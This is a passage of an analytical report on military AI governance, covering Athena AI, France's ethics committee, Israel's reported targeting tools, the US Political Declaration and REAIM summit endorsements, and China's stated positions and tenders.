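The best-documented example is Athena AI, software that recognises people and objects that soldiers may not attack. It looks for signs of surrender or injury, non-combatants and protected symbols, and warns the operator when it finds them. A case study by Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which borrows the method's title, describes what the team did:

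- Lawyers, ethicists and engineers wrote a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months.
- A risk matrix names the person who has to deal with each ethical risk and the date by which they must do it.
- The team can trace every neural network back to its training data, its settings and its results on unseen video.
- Operators can see the software's confidence and the estimated probability of blast damage.

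These records would satisfy an army that wanted traceable drone software. The case study also says the ethical work led to additions to the AI's training. However, it doesn't report how often the software recognises a surrendering soldier, or whether the additions improved this. It also doesn't mention the team dropping a feature or delaying a release.

The Athena AI case study was also not a trial in the usual sense, because the project began in 2018 and held its workshops in 2019, and some of its practices then became tools in the 2021 method. Athena AI's good fit with the method is therefore unsurprising. The case study was written partly by people from the company and from the government-funded centre that helped design the system, although government scientists were also separately evaluating how people use it.

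Athena AI was probably an easy case as well. Its purpose is to prevent unlawful attacks, so careful ethical records help to sell it. Roberson and colleagues report that the resulting reputation brought the company more business. A company that sells software for finding tanks might see the same paperwork as a cost.

The method was not compulsory when it came out. In *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, Devitt and Copeland (2021) describe it as a technical report and acknowledge that Australia had adopted no AI governance framework for its defence organisation. Devitt also co-wrote the method. Roberson and colleagues concluded that wider use would require mandates, for instance in acquisition and testing. It is unclear whether Australia has introduced any since.

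Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions does require Australia and the treaty's other parties to check whether a new weapon would break international law. These legal reviews usually come late in a purchase. The method is meant to get people discussing the same question during design, when engineers can still change the software easily. If Australia wanted to make part of the method binding, the legal review would be a natural place to do it.

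Researchers at the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB have tried a similar exercise. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) combines American, NATO and British work on AI ethics and applies it to three invented scenarios. In one, software on a submarine can't classify a fishing boat as civilian or military. A heat map shows the crew that the software has given too much weight to a harpoon on the boat. This is a good example of what "explainability" could mean in a product, but it doesn't show that any navy has asked for it.

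### France's ethics committee

France's armed forces ministry has had a standing Defence Ethics Committee since January 2020. In April 2021, the committee issued an opinion rejecting fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepting weapons with some autonomous functions if they stay under human command. The rejection is easier to test than NATO's standard of "appropriate" judgment because it specifies a type of weapon that France should not field.

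France isn't publicly known to have fielded a fully autonomous lethal weapon. But the defence minister had already rejected such weapons in 2019, so the committee can't take much credit for this. Its conditions for partly autonomous weapons would be a better test, because the ministry might have had to change a design to meet them.

Arcadia is the obvious later programme to compare with the opinion. Because it is an alternative to Maven, it presumably supports decisions and leaves the choice of targets to people, so the committee's ban would not apply to it. There is no public evidence that the ministry consulted the committee about Arcadia or changed the programme in response to the opinion. Like the British ethics panel, the committee only advises, and the ministry can keep the committee's advice on a particular programme secret.

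### Israel's targeting tools

Israel doesn't seem to have published principles for military AI comparable to those of the United States, the United Kingdom or NATO. But it has used AI to help prepare targets in war.

The most detailed claims come from journalists, especially at +972 Magazine. Opposition members of the German parliament summarised them in questions to their government, printed in the Bundestag's *Einsatz von KI-gestützten Zielsystemen im militärischen Kontext und völkerrechtliche Implikationen* (2026). According to this summary, a system called Lavender used data on up to 2.3 million residents of Gaza to score how likely each was to be a militant, and marked more than 37,000 people as potential targets. The summary also says that operators often had only about 20 seconds to intervene.

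The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian in April 2024 that it did not use AI to identify militants and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

The German government confirmed less than the journalists reported. In its January 2026 answer, it wrote that Israeli forces use AI-supported systems alongside manual analysis to collect and pre-screen possible targets. It said it knew nothing more specific. The use of AI in Israeli targeting is well established, but the figures of 20 seconds and 37,000 names come from reporting that the military disputes.

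The American principles have produced audits, test rules and reports to Congress, and nothing similar is public for Israel. But outsiders know roughly as little about American strikes as about Israeli ones, because the Pentagon hasn't disclosed how closely its staff checked Maven's targets in Iran. There is no public evidence that the American principles made targeting more careful.

Other governments can't easily check either country. The German government noted that neither the UN nor the EU has a mechanism for a conclusive review of such systems, so each state reviews its own. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol that contains Article 36, although the Pentagon's rules require legal reviews of weapons.

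### The Political Declaration and REAIM

The United States tried to spread its approach by launching the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. According to the text in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, states that endorse it accept that military AI should stay within a responsible human chain of command, and that they should weigh its risks and minimise unintended bias.

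Support grew at first. Wang reported in November 2023 that 45 countries had joined, with China "notably absent". Later that month, Vergun (2023) gave the number as 47 in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. By March 2024 it was 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and the endorsers planned three working groups. It is unclear what the groups have achieved.

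The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and each summit produced a non-binding text.

| Text | Date | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (The Hague) | February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration | February 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action (Seoul) | September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
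| Pathways to Action (A Coruña) | February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The United States declined to endorse the latest REAIM text, though it didn't withdraw from the earlier ones. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed the text there, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS (2026) counted 40 three weeks later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, including 24 of NATO's 32 members. Poland and the three Baltic states are missing from that list. Their fear of Russia might be the reason, although Finland and Norway also border Russia and endorsed the text.

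Signalling theory offers one explanation for the drop from 60 endorsements to 45. According to Just Security, the organisers wanted the third text to deal with implementation because the Seoul document was light on it. The new text calls for risk assessments, robust testing, training, and information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Governments that never intended to do the work have more reason to stay away from a more demanding text. But the American government had also changed since Seoul, and some allies may have followed its lead, so the drop is weak evidence that the stronger demands put governments off. RSIS doubts that there will be a fourth summit, and thinks that any future one will have to move beyond such documents.

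### Did endorsing a text change anything at home?

There is no clear public case of a country changing a national procedure because it endorsed the Political Declaration or a REAIM text. The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, a month before the United States launched the declaration, so the declaration can't have caused the revision. Britain issued JSP 936 after endorsing both the declaration and a REAIM text, but based it on its own 2022 principles.

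The Netherlands is where an effect seems most likely, since it hosted the first summit and co-hosted the later ones. In April 2026 two members of parliament asked what the government would do in the short term to lead Europe in responsible AI. Ministers replied in May that the defence ministry was working on a process for acquiring AI responsibly and investigating how to verify and validate military AI (Tweede Kamer, 2026). They also promised to check the output of AI models before operational use, for instance in simulations.

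This may well lead to a real procedure, and the summits may have kept the subject on the ministry's agenda. But more than three years after the summit in The Hague, the Dutch government still described the work as in progress. A month later, it already had firm rules about which nationality could work with Palantir's software.

In an inquiry about Israel, questioners asked the German government whether it saw a need for binding checks on AI in war and how it would put them into practice. The government cited international law, its support for a UN resolution and existing weapon reviews under Article 36, but no new national procedure. It also acknowledged that it had no information of its own on German companies' role in the Israeli systems, because it doesn't collect such data systematically.

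### China's positions and tenders

China's official statements support human control in general terms. In a December 2021 position paper, China urged states to keep weapon systems under human control and follow international humanitarian law. It endorsed the first REAIM text but not the second, mainly because of wording on human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Just Security.

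According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China's representative at A Coruña promised "openness, inclusiveness, and mutual learning" and praised the use of military AI in peacekeeping and humanitarian work. That promise is too vague to check a weapons programme against. The article also describes a Beijing Daily report that attributed the American refusal to sign to Washington's dislike of binding rules on military AI. That explanation is odd because the declaration wasn't binding, and China hadn't signed it either.

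Tenders may be better evidence, because the Chinese military publishes some of what it wants to buy. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 and sorted them by purpose, such as intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance and target recognition. These categories show what the military was buying, but not whether it required companies to keep data records, log the software's decisions or include an off switch.

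A researcher could search the tenders for those terms and compare the years before and after the 2021 position paper. An increase would show that Chinese buyers were asking for such features more often, although ordinary engineering needs could also explain it. Finding no increase would be weaker evidence, because the most sensitive purchases are unlikely to appear in public tenders.
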